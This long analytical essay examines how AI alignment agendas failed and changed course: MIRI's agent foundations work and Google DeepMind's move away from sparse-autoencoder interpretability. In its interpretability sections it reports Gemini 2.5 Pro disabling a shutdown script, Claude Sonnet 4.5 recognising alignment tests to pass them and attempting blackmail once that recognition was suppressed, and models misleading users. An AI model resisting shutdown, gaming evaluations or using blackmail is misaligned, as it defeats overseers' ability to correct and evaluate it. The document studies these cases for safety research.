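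Soares expected the policy to speed up the research overall, but he acknowledged its drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and evaluate researchers, to get feedback from people elsewhere, and to persuade donors that its work deserved support. The longer MIRI held a result back, the more likely others were to waste time rediscovering it.

The policy also made the failure hard to learn from. Outsiders don't know which methods the researchers tried, how many people worked on each, or where they got stuck, so they can't estimate how likely the search was to find a solution. The hydrophone search for Flight 447 had a similar problem because the operators kept no recordings. Soares and Yudkowsky saw the work and can judge it better, but they also designed much of it, and even Soares couldn't say which of his three explanations was right.

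### Where agent foundations went after 2024

In 2021 and 2022 the agent foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it. MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described a communications strategy focused on telling policymakers and the public why they should shut down frontier AI development. The newsletter also announced that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave MIRI at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers.

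MIRI's stated reason was that AI capabilities had advanced quickly, and Soares and Yudkowsky had become more pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in the time available. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's research and didn't call it a failure. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funds, but decided against both. A shortage of money wasn't the problem, since in late 2024 MIRI expected to finish the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

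The researchers had to find their own funding. In August 2024 one of them, Abram Demski, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and hadn't yet secured a grant. Discussing the decision, then applying for grants and jobs, had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. He set up a page where people could fund him directly.

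Someone helping the team look for a new home commented on the newsletter that they had at first thought the split was a serious mistake. After talking to the team, they decided a separate organization would be healthier, because it could raise its own money and set its own agenda without depending on leaders who had lost hope in the work. At that point the team hadn't settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda.

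Other organizations supported some related work. ALTER (2024), an Israeli organization, reported that its American sister project had hired Appel and another researcher to work on mathematical theories of learning agents. But the field was still small in 2025, when McAleese counted eight people in it.

Government funding has since become possible for part of this research. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers. *Learning Theory*, an AISI research agenda online in April 2026, cites Kosoy's work and calls for learning guarantees that apply to agents able to run on the largest real computers, rather than to idealised reasoners that no computer could run. One of its open problems is how to favour simple hypotheses while still allowing an agent to plan optimally in a reasonable time. Most of the agenda, though, concerns how today's neural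 networks learn and generalise. Researchers who want this funding have a reason to bring the theory closer to existing systems, which would also make it easier to test.

MIRI's staff still disagree about how to judge the team's record. In a fundraising discussion (MIRI, 2025), one employee said that, in their personal view, funding the team had been a "slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become foundational to wider discussions of agency. This argument rests on the team's influence, which is easier to demonstrate than progress towards alignment.

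### From several failures to a whole field

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI called it "very unlikely" that the alignment field would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It said that the field, including MIRI itself, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that most of the field was working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties or assuming those difficulties away.

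A simple model can show how much of this conclusion failed agendas could support. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that an alignment solution is out of reach, meaning very unlikely to be found in the time available. Suppose also that each serious agenda has a 0.02 chance of succeeding if a solution is out of reach and a 0.2 chance if one is within reach. A failure then has probability 0.98 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, so each independent failure multiplies the odds that a solution is out of reach by 0.98/0.8, or about 1.2.

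| Independent failures | Chance a solution is out of reach | Chance that the next independent agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 7% |
| 15 | 0.95 | 3% |

Five independent failures raise the probability from 0.50 to 0.73. But if the five agendas share an assumption, and would all fail if it were wrong, they may count as little more than one failure. One failure raises the probability only to 0.55. Real agendas probably fall in between, so the number of failures matters less than how different the approaches were.

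A commenter on the 2024 update made this objection without the arithmetic. They guessed that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the alignment problem, and that many of them had similar basic assumptions. To the commenter, this didn't seem like overwhelming evidence that the situation was hopeless.

The model's apparent support for MIRI depends on giving each person's attempt a 0.2 chance of success if a solution is within reach. On that assumption, ten fully independent failures would raise the probability that a solution is out of reach to 0.88, and twenty would raise it to 0.98. But 0.2 is generous for a problem like this. If each person's chance is 0.02 when a solution is within reach and 0.002 when it isn't, twenty independent failures raise the probability only from 0.50 to 0.59, and shared assumptions would make the rise smaller still. Anyone who thinks these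 attempts settle the matter has to explain why each had a good chance of working.

The commenter also cited the history of physics. In the late nineteenth century, physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that light was supposed to travel through. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the ideas behind special relativity but were too committed to older notions of space and time to take the last step, which Albert Einstein then took suddenly. This is a good example of how a shared assumption can make many failures count as one. It doesn't show how often a stuck field is about to have a breakthrough, because fields that stayed stuck produce fewer famous stories. The practical suggestion holds up better. If earlier attempts failed because of a shared mistake, another attempt with the same assumptions is nearly worthless, while one with different assumptions still has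 about a 10% chance in the model.

MIRI's criticism of other researchers also limits what we can learn from those researchers' failures. If most of the field has been working on unrelated topics, it hasn't really searched for a solution to the core problem, and its failure to find one is almost no evidence about whether one is within reach. The criticism supports the prediction that the field will keep failing if it carries on in the same way. But that failure would come from where people are looking, and choosing different agendas might fix it.

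Most of MIRI's confidence in its pessimism has to come from the prior, meaning arguments about why alignment is hard. MIRI doesn't claim to base its pessimism on the number of failures, and in the model, failures alone could justify it only after at least a dozen or so independent attempts. Critics who point out how little anyone has tried are right that the failures are weak evidence, but they haven't answered the arguments that alignment is hard.

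### Christiano's disagreements, and the replies

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, challenged Yudkowsky on this evidence in June 2022. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), he wrote that Yudkowsky's confidence about the difficulty of alignment seemed to come largely from his own experience of working on it. Christiano argued that society had spent very little total effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail to make significant progress on the large majority of problems that established research fields routinely solve.

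If that is right, MIRI was likely to fail however hard alignment is. Suppose MIRI would fail on 90% of the problems that a normal research field could solve, and on every problem that such a field couldn't. Its failure on a problem would then raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable from 0.50 to only 0.53. If MIRI would fail on just half of the solvable problems, the same failure would raise the probability to 0.67.

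Christiano's example is corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. He argued that MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility is not much evidence that the idea is unworkable. Researchers could build corrigible systems without a single formula, so the failure is stronger evidence against MIRI's approach than against corrigibility itself.

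He also accused Yudkowsky of moving too easily from "this technique doesn't immediately solve the problem" to "research on this technique won't help". A critic can show that one version of a proposal fails, but later researchers can choose a different version. To rule out the agenda, the critic has to show that the objection will still hold whatever they learn. The same standard applies to Soares's doubts about the 2017 programme, since other implementations remain untried after one fails.

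Despite these criticisms, Christiano agreed that many alignment projects didn't make progress on the key difficulties, and that no current plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of changes. He thought the problem might be very hard, and that people could easily fail to solve it even if it turned out to be easy. But he claimed that researchers mostly didn't know how hard it was.

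Much of the dispute depends on whether people can learn how to align stronger systems from experiments with weaker ones. Christiano accepts that there may be only one chance with the first system capable of taking over, but expects researchers to learn a lot from trial and error before then. On that view, alignment research is at an early stage and its success rate should improve. If the lessons don't carry over, researchers could run many successful experiments and still not know how to align stronger systems.

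*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, by a researcher on the more theoretical side of the field, agrees that Yudkowsky makes many confident claims with only vague arguments, but defends his pessimism by comparing alignment to rocket design. If engineers leave something important out of a design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unexpectedly efficient. Alignment also aims at a narrow target, so ignorance should lower confidence in any particular plan. This is a good reason to distrust an untested plan, but it doesn't show how hard a better plan would be to find. The reviewer thinks theory and experiments on existing algorithms are far from exhausted, and wants people to stop advancing AI capabilities while that work continues.

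Yudkowsky replied to the review that he doesn't think theory on paper will solve the problem either. He wants humanity to "back off and augment", which means halting AI development and finding ways to make people more intelligent before anyone tries again. According to the 2024 update, Soares also thinks people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of ability. The failures of a few dozen unaugmented people fit their claim that unaugmented people can't find a solution, but they would also fit the view that the problem needs more unaugmented people with more varied ideas.

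The two sides also disagree about how much MIRI's past judgement should count. Another commenter on the 2024 update said that MIRI was overconfident in 2011 about solving both AI and alignment quickly, and was probably now overconfident in the opposite direction. MIRI's optimism in 2018 fits that criticism. But an organization that gives up a programme after two disappointing years is at least responding to evidence, and its earlier over-optimism doesn't necessarily make its later pessimism wrong.

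Some replies to the update defended MIRI's use of its pessimism in policy work. One commenter, apparently a MIRI staff member, said they would be much less eager for governments to intervene without the premise that nobody will solve alignment in time. In a related reply, a commenter pointed out that policymakers don't have to accept the strongest version of that premise. They can more easily check that the problem is unsolved, that researchers don't agree on how to solve it, and that leading figures think there is a serious chance of not solving it in time. Those claims may be enough to justify government action, and they don't depend on how anyone counts MIRI's failures.

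### How much of the change was due to failure

According to the update, MIRI turned to policy because its leaders had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time and more hope that governments would act. They had less hope for a technical solution because research was slow and AGI seemed closer. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were more impressive than some at MIRI had expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. In 2017, MIRI had given a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by 2035, eighteen years later.

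This example separates the effects of failure and deadlines. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that alignment has a solution, and that if so, a field of constant size would find it at an average rate of 3% a year. Researchers then search for ten years without success. The table compares a known rate with an uncertain one with the same mean (a gamma prior with a = 1).

| Situation | Chance of success before the deadline, known rate | Uncertain rate |
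|---|---|---|
| Before the search, 18 years left | 21% | 18% |
| After ten failed years, still 18 years left | 18% | 13% |
| After ten failed years, 9 years left | 10% | 7% |

If the rate is known, the closer deadline does more than twice as much damage as the ten years of failure. If the rate is uncertain, failure also lowers the estimate of how fast researchers work, and the two effects are about equal. MIRI published no such figures, so the table can't show what changed its leaders' minds. But it shows that they could become much more pessimistic about technical research even if its failure so far had been only mildly informative.

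A more receptive public makes policy work more valuable, but it doesn't change any of these numbers. MIRI was surprised by how reasonably people responded to Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* in March 2023, and by how seriously US senators took the risk of extinction. In its update, MIRI says that policy efforts seem very unlikely to succeed, but that every other plan it knows of seems even less likely to. That comparison could have favoured policy even if MIRI's research had been going well.

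Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme (Stewart, 2024, *April 2024 Newsletter*), disagreed in a footnote to the update. She accepted that MIRI could help with communications and policy in the short term, but thought research was its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more staff for empirical work, as well as technical research that could support safety standards, partly by drawing on MIRI's experience with agent foundations. She also expected more from persuading AI companies and scientific advisers than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years.

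Her objection doesn't depend on optimism about solving alignment in time. Two people can agree that MIRI's research is unlikely to find a solution and still disagree about whether its staff would do more good as researchers or as campaigners. MIRI followed part of her advice when it started a technical governance team in 2024.

It is harder to explain why MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations by the deadline alone, because MIRI's new goal was to remove the deadline. In the illustration, a halt that gave researchers fifty years instead of nine would raise the chance of success from 10% to 33% if the rate is known, or from 7% to 23% if it is uncertain. One reader of the June 2024 newsletter asked why an organization campaigning for a pause wouldn't fund the research that the pause was meant to allow time for. A MIRI staff member answered that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research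 and was open to sponsoring more, but that its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it.

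## Mechanistic interpretability after the search for complete understanding

Interpretability researchers have been more open about their failures than MIRI was. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published its disappointing results along with the tasks, the scores and the simpler methods that did better. In December 2025 it announced that complete understanding was no longer its main goal. The team's results are strong evidence against one popular tool, but much weaker evidence about whether complete understanding is possible.

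### What researchers hoped to find

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network, including the parameters, which stay fixed after training, and the activations, which are the intermediate results as the network processes an input. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, compared this access favourably with neuroscience, where nobody can rerun a brain under the same conditions with one small part changed. But nobody knows what most of the numbers mean. Researchers pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering aimed to find out for nearly the whole network.

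Individual neurons are a poor place to start, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to recover those patterns. An SAE takes the activations at one point in the network, written as a list of numbers x, and computes a much longer list of values f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, called latents. For any given input, nearly all of them are zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activations as

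x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a pattern learned in training and b is a constant. Training rewards a small error between x and x̂ and penalises each latent that isn't zero. To work out what a latent stands for, researchers look at the texts that activate it.

Researchers don't have to specify in advance which concepts an SAE should find, so it might find ones that nobody expected. Many researchers also hoped that each latent would match one clear concept, and that the latents together would account for everything in the activations. Sam Marks, who has used SAEs in his own research, came to think that many people valued them as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that relies on exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability. A partial list of concepts would not be enough for that plan, because a dangerous goal could be among those the SAE missed.

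### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows which concepts a language model really uses, so nobody can directly check whether an SAE has found them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore looked for a practical task on which a good SAE ought to help. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually be useful for ambitious purposes, they should already make something new possible. In March 2025 they reported results for one such task, detecting harmful requests to a chatbot.

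The simpler method was a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activations by a weight fitted to labelled examples, adds up the results, and classifies the request as harmful if the total is high enough. An SAE probe does the same with a few latents in place of the raw activations. The team didn't expect SAE probes to do better on requests like those in the training data, because a linear probe can use everything in the activations. But this might also lead a linear probe to rely on accidental patterns in the examples, so they thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar requests.

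They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The harmful prompts came from the HarmBench dataset and the harmless ones from Alpaca. To some of the harmful prompts they added jailbreaks, texts meant to trick a model into complying. They also made harmless requests that looked harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous instruction contained. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that did not appear in training.

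The table uses AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the linear probe used | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| The SAE's reconstruction of them | 0.0018 lower | 0.048 lower |
| The same, with an SAE trained further on chats | 0.0024 lower | 0.039 lower |

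If the differences in the lower rows are also in AUROC, a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ misranked about one unfamiliar pair in twenty, while a probe on the activations x misranked about one in a thousand or fewer. The SAE had discarded information in the activations that was necessary for the task.

SAE probes did no better. A probe on the single best latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they did worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where the team had hoped for an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

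SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One of the latents that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless prompts included questions. Correcting the flaw also helped the linear probe, so the comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested SAE probes in difficult conditions, such as when labelled data were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. SAE probes did better on some individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods gave no consistent improvement. Ordinary methods could also find accidental patterns in data about as well as SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers called these results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

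Their paper also notes that other researchers had reported few negative results. Each positive study it reviews examined one example in detail, and the alternatives used for comparison with SAEs varied in quality. The favourable record of SAEs before 2025 may therefore partly reflect what people chose to test and publish.

Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research. They cited their own results and other groups' failures in probing, steering models, and removing particular knowledge from them. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find convincing cases where they beat simpler methods. They did not call SAEs useless, and they admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

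### How much the failed tests count against SAEs

The claim that good cases "should not be so hard to find" is about how likely a test is to detect a large advance. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that SAEs are a large advance. If they are, each of four independent tests has a 0.5 chance of showing it. If they aren't, each test still has a 0.1 chance of a favourable result. Four failures then lower the probability that SAEs are a large advance to 0.09. But if the tasks suit SAEs badly, and each test has only a 0.2 chance of showing even a large advance, four failures lower it only to 0.38.

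Marks thinks the probing task was poorly suited to SAEs. He argues that even if an SAE divided a model's activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary one. He thinks the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts.

Smith and colleagues had similar doubts in hindsight and list several things that could have gone wrong. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would struggle. Their SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some, which better training might fix. Or the SAEs may have represented the accidental features of the data as clearly as the meaningful ones, so that nothing would lead a probe to favor the meaningful ones. The researchers guess that several of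 these problems contributed. Only poorly learned or missing concepts would be a reason to expect much from better SAEs.

A reader also suggested that the model may use a concept of harm slightly different from the human one the researchers looked for, though the two usually agree. A linear probe trained on human labels would find the human concept, while an SAE might correctly find the model's. The reader proposed testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of whether SAEs explain the model, though monitoring for harmful requests would still need the human concept.

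Nanda replied to Marks that this one experiment wasn't the only reason he had changed his mind. Several practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many technical faults, and most of the successes seemed narrow or contrived. He also thought a tool justified by its practical use should work on a task as important as detecting harmful intent. These are good reasons to spend less on SAEs, but they don't show whether the SAEs had missed the model's concepts.

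Marks draws a broader conclusion from some of the same failures. When an ordinary classifier outperforms an SAE on a task, he counts that against the need for interpretability in general, because the task did not require understanding the model. An SAE's poor reconstruction of the activations, by contrast, is evidence about SAEs in particular.

### The move to pragmatic interpretability

By July 2025 Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of interpretability was probably dead. He told Wiblin that he had gone from expecting a low chance of an extremely important result to a high chance of a moderately important one. That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained how and why the team had changed direction over the previous year.

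This was partly because SAEs still left out too much. The new latents in larger SAEs captured concepts that smaller SAEs had left in the reconstruction error. The error therefore contained concepts as well as noise, and the team saw no sign that it would go away.

Networks also repair themselves. When researchers switch off one component to see what it does, others may compensate. Suppose a component normally adds 10 points to the score for an answer. If other components supply 7 of those points once it is switched off, the score falls by only 3, and the component seems to matter less than it does. The team says such experiments therefore don't give clean information about cause and effect.

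The behaviour that researchers most want to explain has also become more complicated. Current models write long chains of reasoning, call outside tools, respond to the results, and generate each word with some randomness. An account of how a network produces one word covers only a small part of this behaviour. Researchers have made some progress on networks designed to be easier to understand, but the team doesn't expect the techniques to become efficient enough for the most capable models.

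Newer models sometimes recognise tests, exploit flaws in their training or mislead users in ways that seem deliberate, which earlier models rarely did. Researchers can therefore try out safety methods on real examples. They have also become better at training models to have a particular fault, which lets them check whether a method finds it.

The team now starts with a safety goal, picks a measurable proxy task on today's models to stand in for it, and tries simple methods first. For example, its researchers wanted to know why the model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning, which described a conflict between the shutdown and its instruction to finish some maths problems. When they told the model that shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they ended the project without looking inside the network.

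The team recommends a time limit for exploratory work, ideally two weeks, after which researchers should look for a task that could test whether their insight is real. It also warns against optimising too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

The team criticized its own SAE work for producing results that had little bearing on the main question. It spent much of 2024 on SAEs, often measuring progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of latents. Nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE would be useful, and scores on this measure would probably have improved whether or not the method worked. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper that drew many people to SAEs, the team learned little about whether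 they could make any activation interpretable.

### The Claude Sonnet 4.5 case

Google DeepMind's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

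Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a steering vector, which is the difference between a model's activations on two prompts that differ in one respect, in this case related to testing. Subtracting the vector while the model runs should weaken its recognition of a test. When the team did this, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

The researchers had a very incomplete understanding of the model, but they had found a problem that ordinary tests had missed. SAEs did not beat this simple vector, although a year earlier the Google DeepMind team would have predicted that SAEs would make this kind of steering easier.

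The 8% has two possible explanations. The vector may have weakened the model's recognition of the test and revealed how it would otherwise behave. Or the vector may have included something related to misalignment, so that subtracting it caused the behaviour. Google DeepMind mentions the second possibility in a footnote and thinks it didn't happen here, but says researchers should check for it.

In the post, several other vectors also stopped the model from mentioning the test but didn't lead it to attempt blackmail, one of the misaligned behaviours in the tests. This makes the doubt harder to dismiss. Those vectors may have stopped the model from mentioning the test but not from recognising it, or the vector that produced the blackmail may have had an additional effect. Researchers who tried vectors until misbehaviour appeared could not tell which explanation was right, and the team warns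 against choosing vectors for the amount of misalignment they produce.

The original 0% was unreliable because the model could recognise the tests. But the 8% is also a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Google DeepMind calls today's alignment tests highly contrived.

### What the team changed its mind about

The error in SAEs is mostly evidence against SAEs themselves. Another way of dividing up a network's activity might leave less out, and Google DeepMind's results are weak evidence about methods that don't use a learned list of concepts.

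Self-repair is a problem for the target as well, since it complicates any method that relies on switching parts off. The team also suspects that networks combine a long tail of messy rules of thumb with some clear structure that drives the most important features of their behaviour. It thinks its successes came from the clear structure and that researchers have made little progress on the rest. If that is right, a complete account might exist but be far too long for anyone to use. The team offers this as its overall interpretation and says the pivot doesn't depend on it.

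The success of steering and of reading a model's reasoning is evidence about the alternatives to complete understanding. It makes complete understanding less necessary, without making it less likely to be possible. The team says its strongest argument for the change is that the new approach seems to have more impact. Under the rule for dividing effort, a better alternative is enough reason to move people even if the old agenda is as promising as before.

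The team therefore says it "can't rule out" that more time and investment would achieve the ambitious goal, and it wants ambitious reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several. It advises that the marginal researcher should probably choose pragmatic work. That advice depends on what everyone else is doing, and it will stop being right if enough people follow it. The team finds it hard to tell whether too many people are working on reverse-engineering, but the 2025 headcounts lend some support to its advice, since they put about three times as many people in reverse-engineering as in pragmatic interpretability.

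One commenter on the announcement of the pivot called the outcome entirely foreseeable, and had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved safety problems years earlier. Someone with such a low prior had little to learn from the failure, but a team that had hoped for complete understanding had to change its plans.

### The case for continuing to seek full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which gives his personal view. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, while a proper debugger can reveal several false assumptions at once. He thinks understanding matters most when outward behaviour can't distinguish between two explanations, such as that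 a model is behaving well or that it is only pretending to. The doubt about Sonnet 4.5's 8% is an example.

Gao's other main argument is that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working. This matters because future systems will probably be very different from today's. If researchers only know that a method works on current models, they may get no warning before it fails. He adds that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point.

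A commenter argued that if developers use a measurement of a model's internals to decide how to train it, they reward models whose internals make the measurement misleading. Developers can slow this down by using the measurement sparingly, but every pragmatic method has the problem to some degree. Full understanding might be less vulnerable, because researchers could find the cause of a fault and fix it directly. The commenter considers an agenda promising if it could lead to real progress with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of help from AI, so limited results today don't count heavily against it.

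Gao also argues that ambitious work can measure its progress. Researchers can write down what they think a latent represents, replace its real values with values predicted from that description, and see how much the model's performance drops. They can also test whether a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces a behaviour, still produces it when they neutralise the rest of the network. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so for now researchers have to use less strict versions.

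To show that the weaker tests reflect progress, he makes a comparison with a 2022 study of a simple behaviour, working out which of two names should come next in a sentence. The circuit in that study had more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500. Gao and his colleagues can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activity over general text rather than over examples of the task.

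This is better evidence about the target than another improvement in SAE reconstruction, because it concerns whether researchers can find a small, complete explanation of a behaviour. But Gao's group trained new networks with few connections to make them easier to understand, while the 2022 study examined an ordinary network. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to ordinary networks. He also says that most neurons in his models are much less interpretable than the ones in the circuits, and that the approach can't scale to the most capable models. He hopes to produce a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, and apply what he learns to its successor.

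In one reply, a commenter asked what "full understanding" means. A person can't hold all the detail of a large model in their head. Unlimited time to answer one question at a time doesn't help enough, because hidden structure elsewhere in the network could still make the answer wrong. If the aim is only to give more reliable answers than pragmatic methods do, the commenter saw little reason to call it ambitious. But the commenter liked most of the ambitious agendas and wanted them in the field's portfolio, partly because they seem more likely to apply to very different future systems.

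Gao and his critic disagree more about the goal than about what researchers should do next. Gao concedes that full understanding might be impossible but defends pursuing it as a large bet with a large payoff. The two camps are further apart on how to judge that bet. Google DeepMind wants to judge ambitious methods by whether they help on practical tasks, while Gao thinks researchers should give much more credit for rigour. By DeepMind's standard, an agenda that needs ten years before it can help with anything would look like a failure for nearly all of that time.

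### Whether demanding early results filters out discoveries

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, objected to this standard, arguing that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had worked them out. Asking researchers to choose work that will be useful within ten years could therefore steer them away from fundamental discoveries.

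An early test does less harm the better it picks out the good projects. Suppose that 5 of 100 possible projects would lead to a fundamental discovery after two years of work, and that researchers test all 100 after two weeks and continue only those with a useful early result. If 2 of the 5 good projects and 10 of the other 95 get such a result, the researchers make two discoveries in about 27 project-years. Without the test, they would make all five discoveries in 200 project-years, so the test nearly triples the number of discoveries per project-year.

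If good projects are no more likely than others to produce something useful early, the check is slightly worse than no check, because the two-week trials take time without helping researchers identify good projects. Even with an informative check, researchers permanently miss three of the five discoveries if the field has only 100 projects worth trying. The check is most useful when a field has many ideas and few researchers.

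Google DeepMind partly accepts the objection. It says undirected science may well produce the most important insights, that its own members disagree about how much of it to do, and that some fraction of the field should work this way. But it expects too many people to choose such work anyway, because they enjoy it. It also says researchers can continue past the two weeks if they deliberately decide to.

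Google DeepMind's own post includes a good counterexample to strict early testing. A project that Lindsey supervised began with the vague question of what an AI system's "assistant" character is, and the researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They had no practical questions to test until they found a pattern of activity that seemed to correspond to the character. They could then test, for example, whether strengthening the pattern would make a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have failed if the researchers had tried to define those tests at the start. It attributes the success of Lindsey's team partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

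Someone replied to the commenter that most progress in the world comes from incremental work, and that monitoring a model's reasoning or restricting what it can do might prevent a catastrophe without any deep theory of intelligence. The commenter clarified that he was less worried about pragmatic interpretability than about work whose main result is evidence for politicians. He named agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability as roughly the only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. He claims that relying on engineering alone means relying partly on luck, but not that everyone will die without a deep theory.

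*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) made a related case with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo used glass from spectacle makers near Venice to build a telescope that could show distant ships, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary. He then pointed the telescope at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great astronomical questions of his time, and Bau agreed and added some of that background to the essay.

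The example fits purposeful curiosity better than aimless exploration. Bau's goal also differs from Google DeepMind's. He thinks AI gives people a second example of intelligence to study, and that they should try to understand thinking even if the answer has no practical use. Google DeepMind accepts that its advice about choosing safety goals is less relevant to people who want scientific understanding for its own sake, though it still wants them to test their ideas.

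A later criticism, from the blogger yogesh in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, is that judging methods by task scores leads researchers to neglect understanding. He argues that studying a model's internals takes extra work and that the resulting methods must compete with ones that skip it, so researchers keep whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. His example is NLAs, a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Researchers can't trace which part of the activations led to a description, and the description may include thoughts that the activations don't contain.

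Google DeepMind responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers can use their explanation of a behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it, or try to find a goal that someone else has deliberately trained into a model. This answers the criticism when the explanation leads to a prediction that simpler explanations don't make. It is less convincing for a score like Sonnet 4.5's 8%, which changed for reasons that remain unsettled. Understanding those reasons better would change what people conclude about the model's safety, even if the score stayed the same.

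### Positive results and what they support

Interpretability has also produced unexpected discoveries. In a project supervised by Google DeepMind's team, researchers studying why models make things up found SAE latents that seemed to be active when a model could recall facts about a person or thing. By changing these latents, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question. Google DeepMind counts this as evidence that SAEs are good at revealing unexpected things, even though probes are better when researchers already know what to look for.

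At about the time of the negative SAE results, Anthropic published its work on circuit tracing. It uses transcoders, relatives of SAEs that model what a part of the network computes as well as what it represents. Researchers can follow how one latent influences another and draw a graph of the steps that seem to lead to an answer. They found signs that a language model plans ahead. Gao regards circuit tracing as part of the ambitious agenda, and says it gives up some rigour so that it can be applied to the most capable models.

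A researcher from the SAE project also welcomed Anthropic's work, but for nearly the opposite reason. He liked that it offered ways to prune enormous graphs and accepted that people might have to adjust the results by hand. He thought this meant giving up the idea that such tools reveal the true basic units of a model's computation. The same research can therefore count as progress whether the aim is a complete account or a useful partial one.

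These discoveries make it unfair to call interpretability a failure and are a good reason to keep funding it, but they are weaker evidence that complete understanding is possible. If networks combine clear structure with a long tail of messy rules, researchers should expect early successes with the clear part whether or not they can ever explain the rest. Gao's smaller circuits are somewhat stronger evidence because they explain more of a particular behaviour. Similar results in networks that nobody had simplified in advance would be stronger still.

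Positive findings in this field also need time and criticism before anyone relies on them. Nanda gave Wiblin the example of a well-known study from Bau's group, in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and gave directions to Rome when asked how to get there. Later work suggested that the edit had added a very strong new association without removing the old one. If a user mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model might answer Rome. The study had found something real about how models store facts, but it had not shown that researchers could delete a fact, which would matter a great deal for removing dangerous knowledge.

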